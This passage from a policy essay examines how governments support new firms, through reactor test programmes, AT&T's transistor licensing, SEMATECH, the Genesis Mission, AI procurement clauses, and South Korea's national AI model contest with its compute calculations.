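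Officials also could not easily have known which design was best when they had to choose. A 1954 survey of cost studies put boiling water at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder at 6.5, pressurised water at 6.8 and sodium-graphite at 10.3. According to the survey, even the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive might be within the margin of error.

Water-cooled reactors were probably a good choice for submarines and a defensible one for a power plant the government wanted quickly. The evidence that they were the wrong choice for the whole industry is suggestive at best. The case that the industry committed too early is stronger, because companies ordered dozens of large plants before rival designs, or even large water-cooled reactors, had been properly tested.

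### The breeder programme

Milton Shaw, who had led the Shippingport team, took charge of the AEC's reactor research division in 1964. From about 1968 he put the division's resources into a single design, the sodium-cooled fast breeder, and ended work on the others. Officials expected uranium to run short, which would have made a reactor that produces its own fuel very valuable.

The expected shortage did not happen because prospectors found more uranium. The programme was also slow and expensive, and by the 1970s people worried that its plutonium could help spread nuclear weapons. The government never built the planned prototype at Clinch River, Tennessee. The AEC gave up its other designs and did not get a working breeder industry. That outcome is not disputed, though Rofer is not a neutral judge of the decision, having worked in the Los Alamos reactor division that the AEC closed.

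### The Reactor Pilot Program

The United States is now trying to bring in new reactor firms by changing the rules for testing rather than choosing a design. A company normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to test a reactor on private land. An executive order of May 2025 instead directed the Department of Energy to authorise test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the aim of having at least three reach criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by 4 July 2026.

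In August 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) selected 11 test reactor projects from ten companies. The companies had to pay the full cost of designing, building, operating and dismantling their reactors. One of the ten, Atomic Alchemy, already belonged to another, Oklo, so the programme began with nine independent firms. Their designs varied much more than the commercial reactors of the 1960s. Based on the descriptions in Nuclear News' *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025), three of the ten companies planned to use water as a coolant, three liquid metal, two molten salt and two helium.

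Four reactors met the deadline, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

| Company | Reactor | Criticality in 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear | Mark-0 | 4 June | A prototype that produces electricity |
| Valar Atomics | Ward 250 | June | Raising the reactor's power |
| Deployable Energy | Unity | 1 July (the department says June) | Testing in an Idaho facility in 2027 |
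| Aalo Atomics | Critical Test Reactor, or Aalo-X | 4 July | A 10-megawatt reactor in 2027 |

Deployable was not among the original companies but joined in April 2026 through the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, a follow-on scheme that also covers fuel projects, according to World Nuclear News' *US Launch Pad supports reactor and fuel projects* (2026). So three of the original 11 projects finished on time, still enough to meet the target. Oklo's Groves reactor followed in August, when another participant, Deep Fission, had completed only the first step towards authorisation, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026).

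The programme removed a regulatory barrier but not the financial one. Antares had raised more than $140 million privately, and a firm with an equally good design but no investors could not have taken part. Besides granting permission, the government hosted Antares's and Aalo's tests at the Idaho National Laboratory and supplied Antares's uranium through a Department of Energy allocation.

*NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (Patel, 2026) reports 13 projects from 12 companies in the Launch Pad's second round in August 2026. Eight of the companies were new to the scheme, and the other four had already achieved criticality. Rewarding success while admitting new firms seems sensible, but a race to criticality may favour designs that are quick to start over those that would eventually produce the cheapest electricity.

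### What remains after a zero-power test

All four reactors achieved criticality at zero power, meaning that the chain reaction sustained itself but released almost no energy. John Wagner, who directs the Idaho laboratory, stressed that this was neither full-power operation nor electricity generation (Patel, 2026, *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*). The test confirms that the physics of the core works, but most of the designs that failed in the 1960s had also achieved criticality. The test does not show that the cooling system can remove heat for months at a time, that the fuel will withstand heat and radiation, or that anyone can build the reactor at a price customers will pay.

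The companies have plans for the next stage. Aalo used a full-size core in its test and hopes to power a data centre on the site in 2027 (World Nuclear News, *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline*, 2026). Unity will run in an Idaho facility built for testing microreactors (World Nuclear News, *Deployable Energy to test its Unity nuclear battery in DOME*, 2026). Antares expects its first deployments, for defence and space customers, in 2028.

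Commercial sales also require a licence from the NRC. The Department of Energy promises that designs it has approved will move through NRC licensing faster, but it cannot grant the licence. In August 2025 neither Antares nor Valar had begun working with the NRC. The NRC may also reject an application, as it did with Oklo's earlier one in 2022.

Fuel supply may hold back some designs more than others. Existing plants run on low-enriched uranium, so it already has a supply chain. Deep Fission cites this as an advantage of its water-cooled reactor. Antares uses more highly enriched uranium in a special coated form and depends on the government to allocate it. The long-standing lead of light-water reactors therefore still helps new firms with similar designs. The Department of Energy is trying to narrow this gap in fuel supply with a separate pilot programme for fuel factories, and the Launch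 Pad's August round included companies working on enrichment, conversion and fabrication.

### Signs that a commitment is premature

The clearest warning in the reactor industry was that companies ordered reactors larger than any they had tested. An agency should hesitate before buying many units that are several times larger than any that has run for a year.

A government should also ask whether the design it is funding was developed for a different use. A submarine needs a compact reactor and can tolerate a high price, whereas a power plant has plenty of space but must compete with coal on price. The Navy's experience was evidence that water reactors worked, but it did little to show that they were the cheapest way to generate electricity.

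Eligibility rules can commit an agency to one design without anyone openly deciding to do so. In 1962, for example, few reactors other than light-water designs counted as "proven technologies". An agency can avoid this by specifying output, safety and cost instead of a design. The government's stake in Intel, by contrast, favours one chip supplier but not necessarily one chip architecture, because Intel also makes chips for other companies.

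A government that commits to a design because of a forecast should plan how to change course if the forecast proves wrong. The AEC's commitment to the breeder reactor depended on a predicted uranium shortage. The agency could have kept small teams working on gas or molten-salt reactors and reviewed the uranium estimates every few years.

### What it costs to keep several designs

If the first plant cost 100, Zimmerman's percentages imply that six plants of one design would cost about 526 in total. Three plants each of two designs would cost about 545, or 3.6% more. The extra cost is much smaller than in the earlier second-sourcing example because most of the learning comes from the first plant.

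Suppose the government then expects its industry to build 20 more plants at about 84.5 each. If the second design turned out to be 10% cheaper, switching to it would save about 169. The extra 19 would therefore be worth paying if the second design had more than about a one in nine chance of being that much cheaper. This calculation leaves out separate research programmes and fuel factories, which could cost far more than the lost learning, and it assumes that three plants are enough to show which design is better.

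Supporting several designs costs less if the government drops some after research and testing, before building full-size plants. But success in a small test can fail to carry over to a larger plant. The Hallam reactor was meant to repeat the success of a smaller sodium reactor, with significant changes to the design, and it failed. A government that eliminates designs based on zero-power tests would have even less evidence, so at least two different designs should probably reach sustained operation before large orders begin.

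Early military orders could help pay for trying more than one reactor design. The US Air Force has selected Antares, whose reactor uses sodium heat pipes, to supply a base in San Antonio. In 2025 it also said it intended to give Oklo, which is developing a fast reactor, a contract for a base in Alaska. The Air Force would learn more from two small orders than from one large one, provided that neither contract commits it to using the same reactor at later bases.

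## Sharing the technology through licences and joint projects

Even when an agency pays for several suppliers and several designs, one company can control the patents, data or know-how that all the others need. A rival must then buy a licence, find a way around the patents or stay out of the market. The agency has the most power to prevent this before it signs the first award, while the recipient still wants the money.

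In the United States, recipients of federal research money usually keep the rights to their inventions. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and small firms keep the patents, and presidents later extended the policy to large companies. The government gets a free licence, which its contractors can use when they work for it, but the licence does not cover a competitor's sales to private customers. An agency can sometimes force the owner to license others, for example if the owner is not bringing the invention to market, but no agency did so in the Act's first four decades.

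Defence contracts have separate rules for technical data and software, which depend on who paid for the development. If the Department of Defense paid for all of it, it can generally pass the data to anyone. If the supplier shared the cost, the department can at first give the data to other firms only for government work. If the supplier paid for everything, the department can share very little, so it may have no right to hire a second manufacturer. SBIR winners get 20 years of protection for their data even though the government paid for the development. This stops large contractors from copying a new firm's work, but it also shields that firm from later entrants.

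### How AT&T shared the transistor

AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in late 1947 without direct military funding. AT&T held the main patents and could have kept the technology largely to itself. But in January 1949 the Justice Department sued to break up the company's monopoly on telephone equipment. According to Mowery, AT&T may have avoided charging high prices for licences so as not to draw attention to its market power. The armed forces, which had begun to support the research, also encouraged the company to share the technology.

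Bell Labs taught transistor technology at two symposia. The first, in September 1951, brought together 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 university scientists. The armed forces then paid to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. The second, in April 1952, lasted nine days and covered manufacturing. It drew more than 100 people from about 40 companies and included a tour of AT&T's transistor factory in Pennsylvania.

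AT&T charged $25,000 in advance for a licence and credited it against later royalties. (Mowery writes that companies paid before attending the second symposium, but according to other accounts about 30 of them signed up afterwards.) The royalty was 5% of the selling price at first and 2% from 1953. At the lower rate, the advance covered the royalties on $1.25 million of sales. Even a start-up could afford the advance. For Fairchild, it would have been less than 2% of the $1.4 million the company started with.

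Jack Kilby learned about transistors on Bell's course while working for Centralab, and later made an integrated circuit at Texas Instruments. Sony took a licence in 1953, when it was struggling to stay in business, and later sold more than 1.5 million units of a pocket radio. The policy therefore helped foreign entrants as well as American ones.

In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021) estimated how much the licences and the teaching mattered. They compared later patents' citations to the transistor patents with citations to similar patents from other companies. Citations to the transistor patents jumped after 1952. Companies that had attended the symposia increased their inventions the most relative to their earlier output, but most of the total increase came from inventors who had not attended, which suggests that the licences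 helped even without the teaching. Some of what the second symposium taught was soon out of date because it concentrated on a type of transistor that a better one was about to replace.

AT&T stopped charging royalties on these patents in 1956, and Nagler and colleagues found no further increase. Charging everyone the same modest price seems to have worked about as well as licensing for free. A funder that wants other firms to follow its first recipient may therefore not need to insist on free licences, which the recipient will resist. It may be enough to fix the price in advance and require the recipient to license to anyone who pays it.

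### What the 1956 decree did

The Justice Department wanted to separate AT&T from its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Department of Defense lobbied against this because it relied on Bell Labs for military research. AT&T settled in January 1956 by agreeing to a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The licensing requirement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents.

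Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, matched 4,533 of these patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technical fields that had as many citations before the lawsuit. Until 1954, other companies cited both groups at almost the same rate. They then cited the AT&T patents more often until about 1960, when the average AT&T patent in the sample expired. The increase began a year before the decree, but AT&T had already proposed compulsory licensing to settle the case. The table shows the estimated change in citations from 1955 to 1960.

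| Who cited AT&T's patents | Change due to the decree |
|---|---|
| All other companies and inventors | +17% |
| Young and small companies, and individual inventors | +32% |
| Older or larger companies | +6% |
| Four companies that already had patent agreements with AT&T | No effect |

Young and small inventors made up about a third of those citing AT&T's patents, but they produced around 70% of the increase. General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and ITT did not cite the patents more (last row), which suggests that the increase did not happen simply because AT&T's fields became more promising in 1955. Watzinger and colleagues also found no increase among former Bell inventors and their collaborators, so the effect did not come from staff leaving and taking their knowledge with them.

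The decree had no measurable effect in telecommunications, the industry it was supposed to open. AT&T's telephone companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a newcomer could use the patents but had almost nobody to sell to. In their 2020 published version, Watzinger and colleagues again found a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

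Semiconductor start-ups were in a much better position, because they could get both a cheap licence and military orders. A funder that opens a technology but keeps buying from the company that invented it should expect less entry. The Department of Defense helped spread the transistor, but it also helped save the arrangement between AT&T and Western Electric that kept other equipment makers out.

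Citations measure invention, and a firm can patent something without ever selling it. The results are also weak evidence of how compulsory licences would affect other inventors' willingness to do research. AT&T built on its own patents slightly less after the decree, but the loss was less than a third of the gain elsewhere. However, AT&T had unusual reasons to keep doing research, because regulators allowed it a set return on its investment and it could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents. A start-up whose main asset is one patent would have more reason to stop, or to refuse public money that required it to license the patent.

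### SEMATECH

Companies can also share technology by doing research together. In 1987, when Japanese firms were overtaking American ones in memory chips, 14 US companies founded a research consortium called SEMATECH. The founders, which included Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, together accounted for around four-fifths of American chip manufacturing. The Department of Defense contributed about $100 million a year until 1996, and the members roughly matched it. Foreign-owned companies could not join.

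Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large firms. A company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5%, while one with $5 billion would have paid 0.3%.

Small chip makers objected to SEMATECH. The best-known critic, T. J. Rodgers, who ran Cypress Semiconductor, argued that taxpayers were subsidising large companies that did not need help. Critics also complained that members got early access to manufacturing equipment that suppliers had developed with SEMATECH's support. This could hurt a small firm more than receiving no subsidy, because its larger competitors could use better machines first.

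Individual firms tend to neglect research that benefits the whole industry, and SEMATECH's supporters hoped it would increase such research. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared members' research spending with that of other American chip companies before and after 1987. It estimated that membership reduced members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. That is three times the government's contribution, so total spending probably fell even with the public money included.

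A cut in research spending like this can be beneficial, because ten companies that were each paying to solve the same problem could solve it once together and save most of the money. But those savings would have given the members a good reason to fund SEMATECH themselves, and they did keep it going after the government stopped paying. Irwin and Klenow's result therefore suggests that the subsidy replaced private money. The estimate is open to doubt because the companies chose whether to join, and large firms may have been about to cut their research budgets anyway.

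SEMATECH mainly helped incumbents. Members shared the cost of research that an outsider had to pay for alone, which raised the relative cost of entering chip manufacturing. Outsiders benefited somewhat after the consortium put more of its money into equipment suppliers, because they could eventually buy the improved machines. Many of the new American chip companies of those years avoided this disadvantage by designing chips and paying others to make them.

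### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy is now running a much larger joint effort with private companies, the Genesis Mission. The White House announced it in November 2025, and it aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By July 2026 it was a $5 billion programme with contributions from several agencies (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). The companies continue to build their own models, so it is not a single national AI project.

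The department contributes research awards, scientific data, and the supercomputers and experimental facilities of its national laboratories. The companies contribute models, chips, cloud computing and engineers. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations. Most were large technology companies or leading AI developers, but a few were start-ups, such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI, which use AI to discover materials. The department set up a consortium for a wider group of partners in February 2026.

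In October, 11 partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Anthropic also contributed, although the Department of Defense still excluded it. Credits usually cost a supplier less than their face value, so the companies are giving up less than $2.4 billion. They may also gain future customers, since scientists who build their software around one company's chips or models will find it harder to switch later. A small AI developer cannot match an offer of this size.

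A small firm can, however, join a research team. The department required large teams applying for a share of $293 million in awards to include a private partner, and encouraged small teams to do the same. Wilkinson reports that more companies took part in the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofit organisations. This gives small firms an opening, though the count does not separate newcomers from established suppliers.

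Fewer than 6% of the proposals won funding. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* puts the number of proposals at more than 5,000. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the first year's total reached 297 projects in October, after the department added 12 second-phase and six first-phase awards. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) puts the combined value of the new second-phase awards at $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. A share of an award that size could help a start-up build a business in AI for chemistry, but it would not be enough to build a frontier model.

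Some of the money may have come from funds meant for other research. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, denies reports that the department's science office is diverting research funds to it.

The mission's long-term effect on entry will depend partly on who can use the results. The executive order that created it calls for clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, and leaves the details to the department. If a company can keep the models and data its team produces, the mission may strengthen the first group of partners, much as SEMATECH did. The department could instead let partners keep their patents but require them to offer licences at a standard price, like those AT&T offered in 1952. It could also publish data that came entirely from its own laboratories.

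### Contract terms that make switching easier

When an agency buys a finished product, it can use the contract to make changing suppliers easier later. For example, it can require data portability, which lets it take its data to another supplier in a usable form. For an AI service, that data should include the documents the agency uploaded, the instructions its staff wrote, and the tests it uses to check answers. An agency that has adapted a model to its own work can take the training examples elsewhere, but usually not the adapted model, because that still belongs largely to the developer.

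Open interfaces let one company's product connect to another's through published specifications. If a drone's navigation software has an open interface, a government agency can replace the software without buying a new drone, and a start-up can compete to supply the software alone. US law requires major defence programmes to use this modular approach where practicable.

Government use rights determine what an agency can do with a product, including whether it can let another company work on it. An agency with broad rights can hire someone else to maintain the software if it is unhappy with its supplier.

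The same rights can deter a newcomer from bidding. Suppose a start-up has spent $20 million on navigation software and an agency offers it a $5 million contract. If the agency could give the source code to a larger contractor, the start-up would be risking its main asset for a quarter of what it cost to develop. It would lose much less by publishing the interface and keeping the code private. An agency that wants to switch suppliers easily and attract new bidders should therefore ask for rights to the interfaces between products before rights to their internal workings.

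Portability can also be costly for a small supplier, which may have to build export tools that no private customer has requested. But a newcomer usually has more to gain than an incumbent from rules that help customers leave.

### M-25-22 and the GSA clause

The White House budget office made some of these protections federal policy in April 2025 with a memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22. It covers contracts that agencies put out to bid from October 2025. Agencies must take steps to avoid dependence on one supplier, such as requiring portable data and models, clear licensing terms and transparent prices. Suppliers may not use an agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. That should help later entrants, because the first supplier cannot use its privileged access to government data to improve what it sells to other customers. The memorandum also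 favours AI developed in the United States, so it does less to help foreign firms.

The Trump administration sought much broader rights in 2026. In March, two months after Defense Secretary Hegseth's "any lawful use" order, GSA proposed a clause that would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful government purpose. Contractors objected that the terms conflicted with normal commercial licences and would make them responsible for models that other companies had built.

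GSA published a revised draft and took comments until 3 August. Contractors thought it was better but wanted more changes (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). They worried that the clause might exclude open-source AI, and they disliked its "unbiased AI principles". GSA made some of the changes industry groups had requested, and the final clause took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

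These objections came mostly from large companies, but small ones have more at stake. A start-up that builds an application on another company's model cannot grant the government rights it does not have. If the model's developer refuses to allow every lawful use, the start-up must change models or give up the contract. Many small suppliers avoid that problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A rule that excluded those models would leave these suppliers dependent on the few developers that sell access to closed ones.

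Open-weight models may also give the government the control it wants without a special licence. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government holding a model's weights does not depend on the developer's policies or finances, because nobody can withdraw the model. This is correct for the version the government already has, but it would still need someone to supply the next one. Grogan also claims that open models have reached the frontier, but in late 2026 the best ones were still some months behind the leading closed models, so an agency that used only open models would give up some performance.

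An agency buying a closed model could ask for the right to keep using the version it bought, on the original terms, for a year after the contract ends or a dispute begins. The Department of Defense took a little over six months to replace most of its use of Claude, so a year would probably have been long enough. A small developer could accept that condition more easily than a permanent licence for every lawful purpose.

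## Supporting new AI developers with compute, data and contests

A licence or a place in a joint project is little use to a new AI developer without training data and processors, both of which governments can supply. Since 2023, several governments have given developers computing time, and some have chosen the recipients by contest. Some young firms have built respectable language models with this help, but none had caught up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google by late 2026.

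### What police data did for Chinese facial-recognition firms

When a Chinese police department hires a company to analyse its surveillance video, the company can also use the footage to train its algorithms. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether such companies then released more commercial software, such as systems that track shoppers in a store. Government work might equally have crowded out commercial work by taking up engineers' time.

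The study linked 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms to almost three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019, and to the official register of new software. Outsiders could not see how much footage each firm received, so the study used the number of local cameras per resident as a proxy. It classed a police contract as data-rich if the local area had an above-median number of high-resolution cameras per resident when the firm won the contract, and as data-poor otherwise.

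Beraja and colleagues then measured how much each firm's output changed after its first police contract, and compared that change between the two groups. Both groups had won police contracts, so the effects of the money and prestige that come with any such contract should largely cancel out.

Three years later, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-poor ones (95% range roughly 0.8 to 2.9), an increase of 20% on their output before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for government, so the commercial gain did not come from reducing government work. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang suggests that the same algorithm can be used for both kinds of customer, so a firm doesn't have to choose which of them its engineers work for.

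By the same estimates, firms with data-poor police contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, so the extra data accounts for only roughly a quarter of the total rise among firms with data-rich contracts.

The comparison could mislead if police in heavily watched cities hired better firms, but the two groups' output had followed similar paths before the contracts. The result held after adjustments for firms' age, funding and earlier output. It also held without Beijing and Shanghai, and for subsidiaries whose parent company had already won government work and so had less reputation to gain. I think a more serious weakness is that the number of registered products is a poor measure of their quality or sales.

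For entry, the ages of the winners matter as much as the size of the effect. Firms with at least one government contract were founded in 2009 on average, while those with none were founded in late 2013. The winners of data-rich contracts were even older. Firms also bid lower for those contracts, presumably because they regarded the data as part of the payment, and a start-up short of cash would find it hard to bid lower. Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that giving data to particular firms could discourage others from entering.

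The result probably does not carry over to general-purpose models. Facial recognition needs many images of the same people from different angles, which the police had and private firms could not easily get. Language models learn mostly from web pages, books and code that developers can collect or buy, and from material they generate with their own computers. In the study's theory, government data may have no effect where private data is a close substitute. Even within China, *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes institutional and technical obstacles to sharing government data in other sectors.

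Health records and satellite images are closer parallels, because governments hold a great deal of both. A start-up building a medical model might gain more from a health service's records than from a cash grant that costs the state the same amount. But patients may object, and Beraja and colleagues stress that any such policy must take into account the harm to privacy and civil liberties. In the United States, the White House memorandum on buying AI bars companies from using government data this way unless the agency consents.

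### South Korea's contest

South Korea's contest is the most ambitious. It began in June 2025 with the goal of producing a Korean language model that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants. Four were from established companies (Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom and NC AI), and the fifth, Upstage, was a start-up. The ministry planned to eliminate teams in stages until two remained.

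The main prize at each stage is time on rented processors. Each team had about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the first half of 2026, and the remaining teams get about 1,000 each in the second half. In the Korean-language report *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026), an official valued the larger allocation at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team for six months.

The first elimination, in January 2026, involved a dispute over what counts as building a model independently. A developer can start with random weights and train all of them itself, or save a lot of money by reusing parts of an open-weight model. The head of another Korean AI company accused Upstage of deriving its model from one by the Chinese developer Zhipu. Upstage showed its training records in public, and the accuser apologised.

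Naver Cloud's model used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen to convert images into a form the model could process. Naver said this was a standard part that it could replace. The ministry decided that each team had to train its own weights, so it dropped Naver even though the company's scores were high enough to continue. The ministry also dropped NC AI because of low scores.

A strict rule against reusing open components makes entry more expensive, because reuse is one of the few ways a small firm can save on computing. The rule makes sense if the government wants people in the country who can build the next model without help, but it is hard to defend if the government only wants a useful model, since Alibaba cannot take back weights that Naver has already downloaded.

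### How the best-scoring team lost

The ministry filled a vacancy with Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff. In August 2026 it eliminated Motif too, in a round that gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' ratings. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reported that Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used benchmark, ranking first among models from outside the United States and China and tenth in the world. Upstage's model scored 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31.

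Those large gaps counted for little because the index made up only 25 of the 100 points. If the ministry converted scores in proportion, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth four points in the contest. The gap between the best and worst teams was up to 2.4 points in the experts' assessments and five in the users' ratings, enough to cancel that lead. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said Motif had done less well on usability and practical application.

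These criteria favour companies that already have customers. The ministry praised SK Telecom for its large commercial deployments and Upstage for putting its model into the Daum internet portal. Motif had less opportunity to do either. Current use partly reflects how long a firm has been in business, though an agency can reasonably want a model that people will use.

Some critics also alleged that a team had tuned its model to do well on the benchmarks. The ministry consulted Artificial Analysis, which found no evidence of systematic memorisation, and the ministry did not count the complaint in the scoring. Motif filed an objection and asked for the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The objection evidently failed, because the same three teams were still competing in October.

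Motif is nonetheless the contest's best evidence of market entry. It is a small firm that joined halfway through and built a model that beat those of two large companies on a public benchmark. It is impossible to tell how much the government's processors helped, because Motif was good enough to be selected before it received them.

### A second, larger Korean project

By autumn 2026 the government had concluded that the contest would not produce a frontier model. Ryu told reporters in October that support on the scale of 1,000 processors per team was too little to keep up with frontier models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, acknowledged that many Korean workplaces still used Chinese open-weight models. He defended the contest by pointing out that Korea produced eight "notable" AI models in 2025, third after the United States and China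 (서, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*). Not all eight can be attributed to the contest, because the teams started work only in August 2025.

The government blames the pace of progress abroad. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when officials designed the contest, and that Korea had lacked a strategy. His criticism has some force, because a target of 95% of the leaders' performance requires a team to keep improving about as fast as they do, while the support was growing by less than a third every six months.

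The ministry is due to choose the contest's two finalists in February 2027. The government has also proposed investing 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in a separate frontier AI project. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors and 800 billion won to training data (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The state would take equity in return, and companies would have to match the investment with private funds.

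The project comes on top of about $16 billion for AI, chips and data centres in 2027, according to Stan's *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (2026). The ministry planned to invite applications as soon as the National Assembly approved the 2027 budget. The Assembly approved it on 2 December, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026).

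*Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) reports that firms outside the current contest can apply, and Ryu has promised start-ups a fair chance. The matching requirement will make that promise hard to keep, because a start-up could hardly raise the trillions of won needed to lead a consortium, though it could join one led by a richer company.

Even for the new project, Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest US companies and said the goal should be the level of China's best open models. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts the older contest will still have a purpose if the new project succeeds, because companies and agencies would use the better model (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

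The ministry also regrets the stigma that Ryu said elimination had created for the losers, though he thought the risk unavoidable when processors were scarce. A well-publicised defeat may put off investors.

### Schemes elsewhere

Most other governments offer computing time without a knockout contest. The table gives budgets that they announced between 2023 and 2025.

| Scheme | Public money | Who gets the computing time, and how | Results |
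|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource, a pilot since 2024 | Agencies and companies contribute resources; a task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years | Mainly university researchers and teachers, free, after a review of their proposals | Hundreds of research and teaching projects |
| EU AI gigafactories (planned) | A €20 billion fund for up to five sites | Start-ups can already use the EU's existing supercomputers free for research | Small and medium-sized models from existing machines |
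| Japan's GENIAC | About ¥8.4 billion for the first group in 2024, with more for later groups | Companies and research groups, which get a subsidy towards their computing bills | Dozens of Japanese-language and specialised models |
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years | Start-ups, researchers and agencies, at subsidised hourly rates; chosen model developers get large blocks | Models of up to 105 billion parameters from the start-up Sarvam |
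| Britain's AI Research Resource | £225 million for its largest machine, Isambard-AI | Researchers and some small firms, free, by application | Mostly academic research |

The American and British schemes mainly serve research, so judging them by the number of companies they create would be unfair. The Japanese and Indian schemes do aim to build up domestic developers.

Public computing helped Mistral, a French start-up that became Europe's best-known model developer, but the company would very likely have entered the market without it. When Mistral released its first model in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer in Italy, for their help. But it had raised €105 million from investors three months earlier and also used a commercial cloud provider.

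The same doubt applies to the best-known recipients in Asia. Sakana AI had already raised $30 million when it took part in GENIAC's first round, and Sarvam had raised $41 million more than a year before the Indian government selected it. In both cases, officials backed firms that private investors had already funded. The computing time may have let these firms attempt larger models sooner, which is useful but a smaller achievement than creating a new firm.

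### How far the processors go

A scheme's budget is a poor guide to what a recipient can train, because prices vary and several teams may share the machines. It is more informative to work out the training compute, meaning the total number of calculations:

compute = processors × calculations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

A B200 can do about 2.25 × 10^15 calculations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Developers rarely get more than about 40% of the theoretical speed over a long run. Six months is about 1.58 × 10^7 seconds. A Korean team with 1,000 processors can therefore do

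1,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 1.58 × 10^7 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 calculations

If a frontier run in 2026 costs $300 million, as estimated earlier, and the developer pays $3 an hour for each B200, the money buys 100 million B200-hours. That is enough for about 3.2 × 10^26 calculations, about 23 times as many as the Korean team can do. The next table applies the same method to other allocations.

| Allocation | Calculations | Share of a $300 million run |
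|---|---|---|
| Tilde, a Latvian firm: 2 million processor-hours on the EU's LUMI machine | 1.1 × 10^24 | 0.3% |
| A Korean contest team: 1,000 B200s for six months | 1.4 × 10^25 | 4% |
| Sarvam: 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months | 2.6 × 10^25 | 8% |
| All of Isambard-AI: 5,448 processors for six months | 3.4 × 10^25 | 10% |
| Korea's proposed frontier project: 10,000 Vera Rubins for six months | 4.3 × 10^26 | 130% |
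| One planned EU gigafactory: 100,000 B200s for six months | 1.4 × 10^27 | 440% |

The last two rows are the least certain. The Korean figure assumes that a Vera Rubin does three times the work of a B200. The European figure assumes that a gigafactory uses B200s and that one developer gets all of them, which no government has proposed. The shares also depend on the $3 hourly price. The Korean ministry's estimate works out at nearly $7 an hour, and if a leading developer paid that much, the Korean team's share would rise from 4% to about 10%.

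However, the calculation assumes that a team uses its whole allocation on one successful run. If a Korean team kept 20% for the final run, a high share by the standards of OpenAI or Z.ai, and used the rest on experiments, the final run would have less than 1% of the frontier run's compute.

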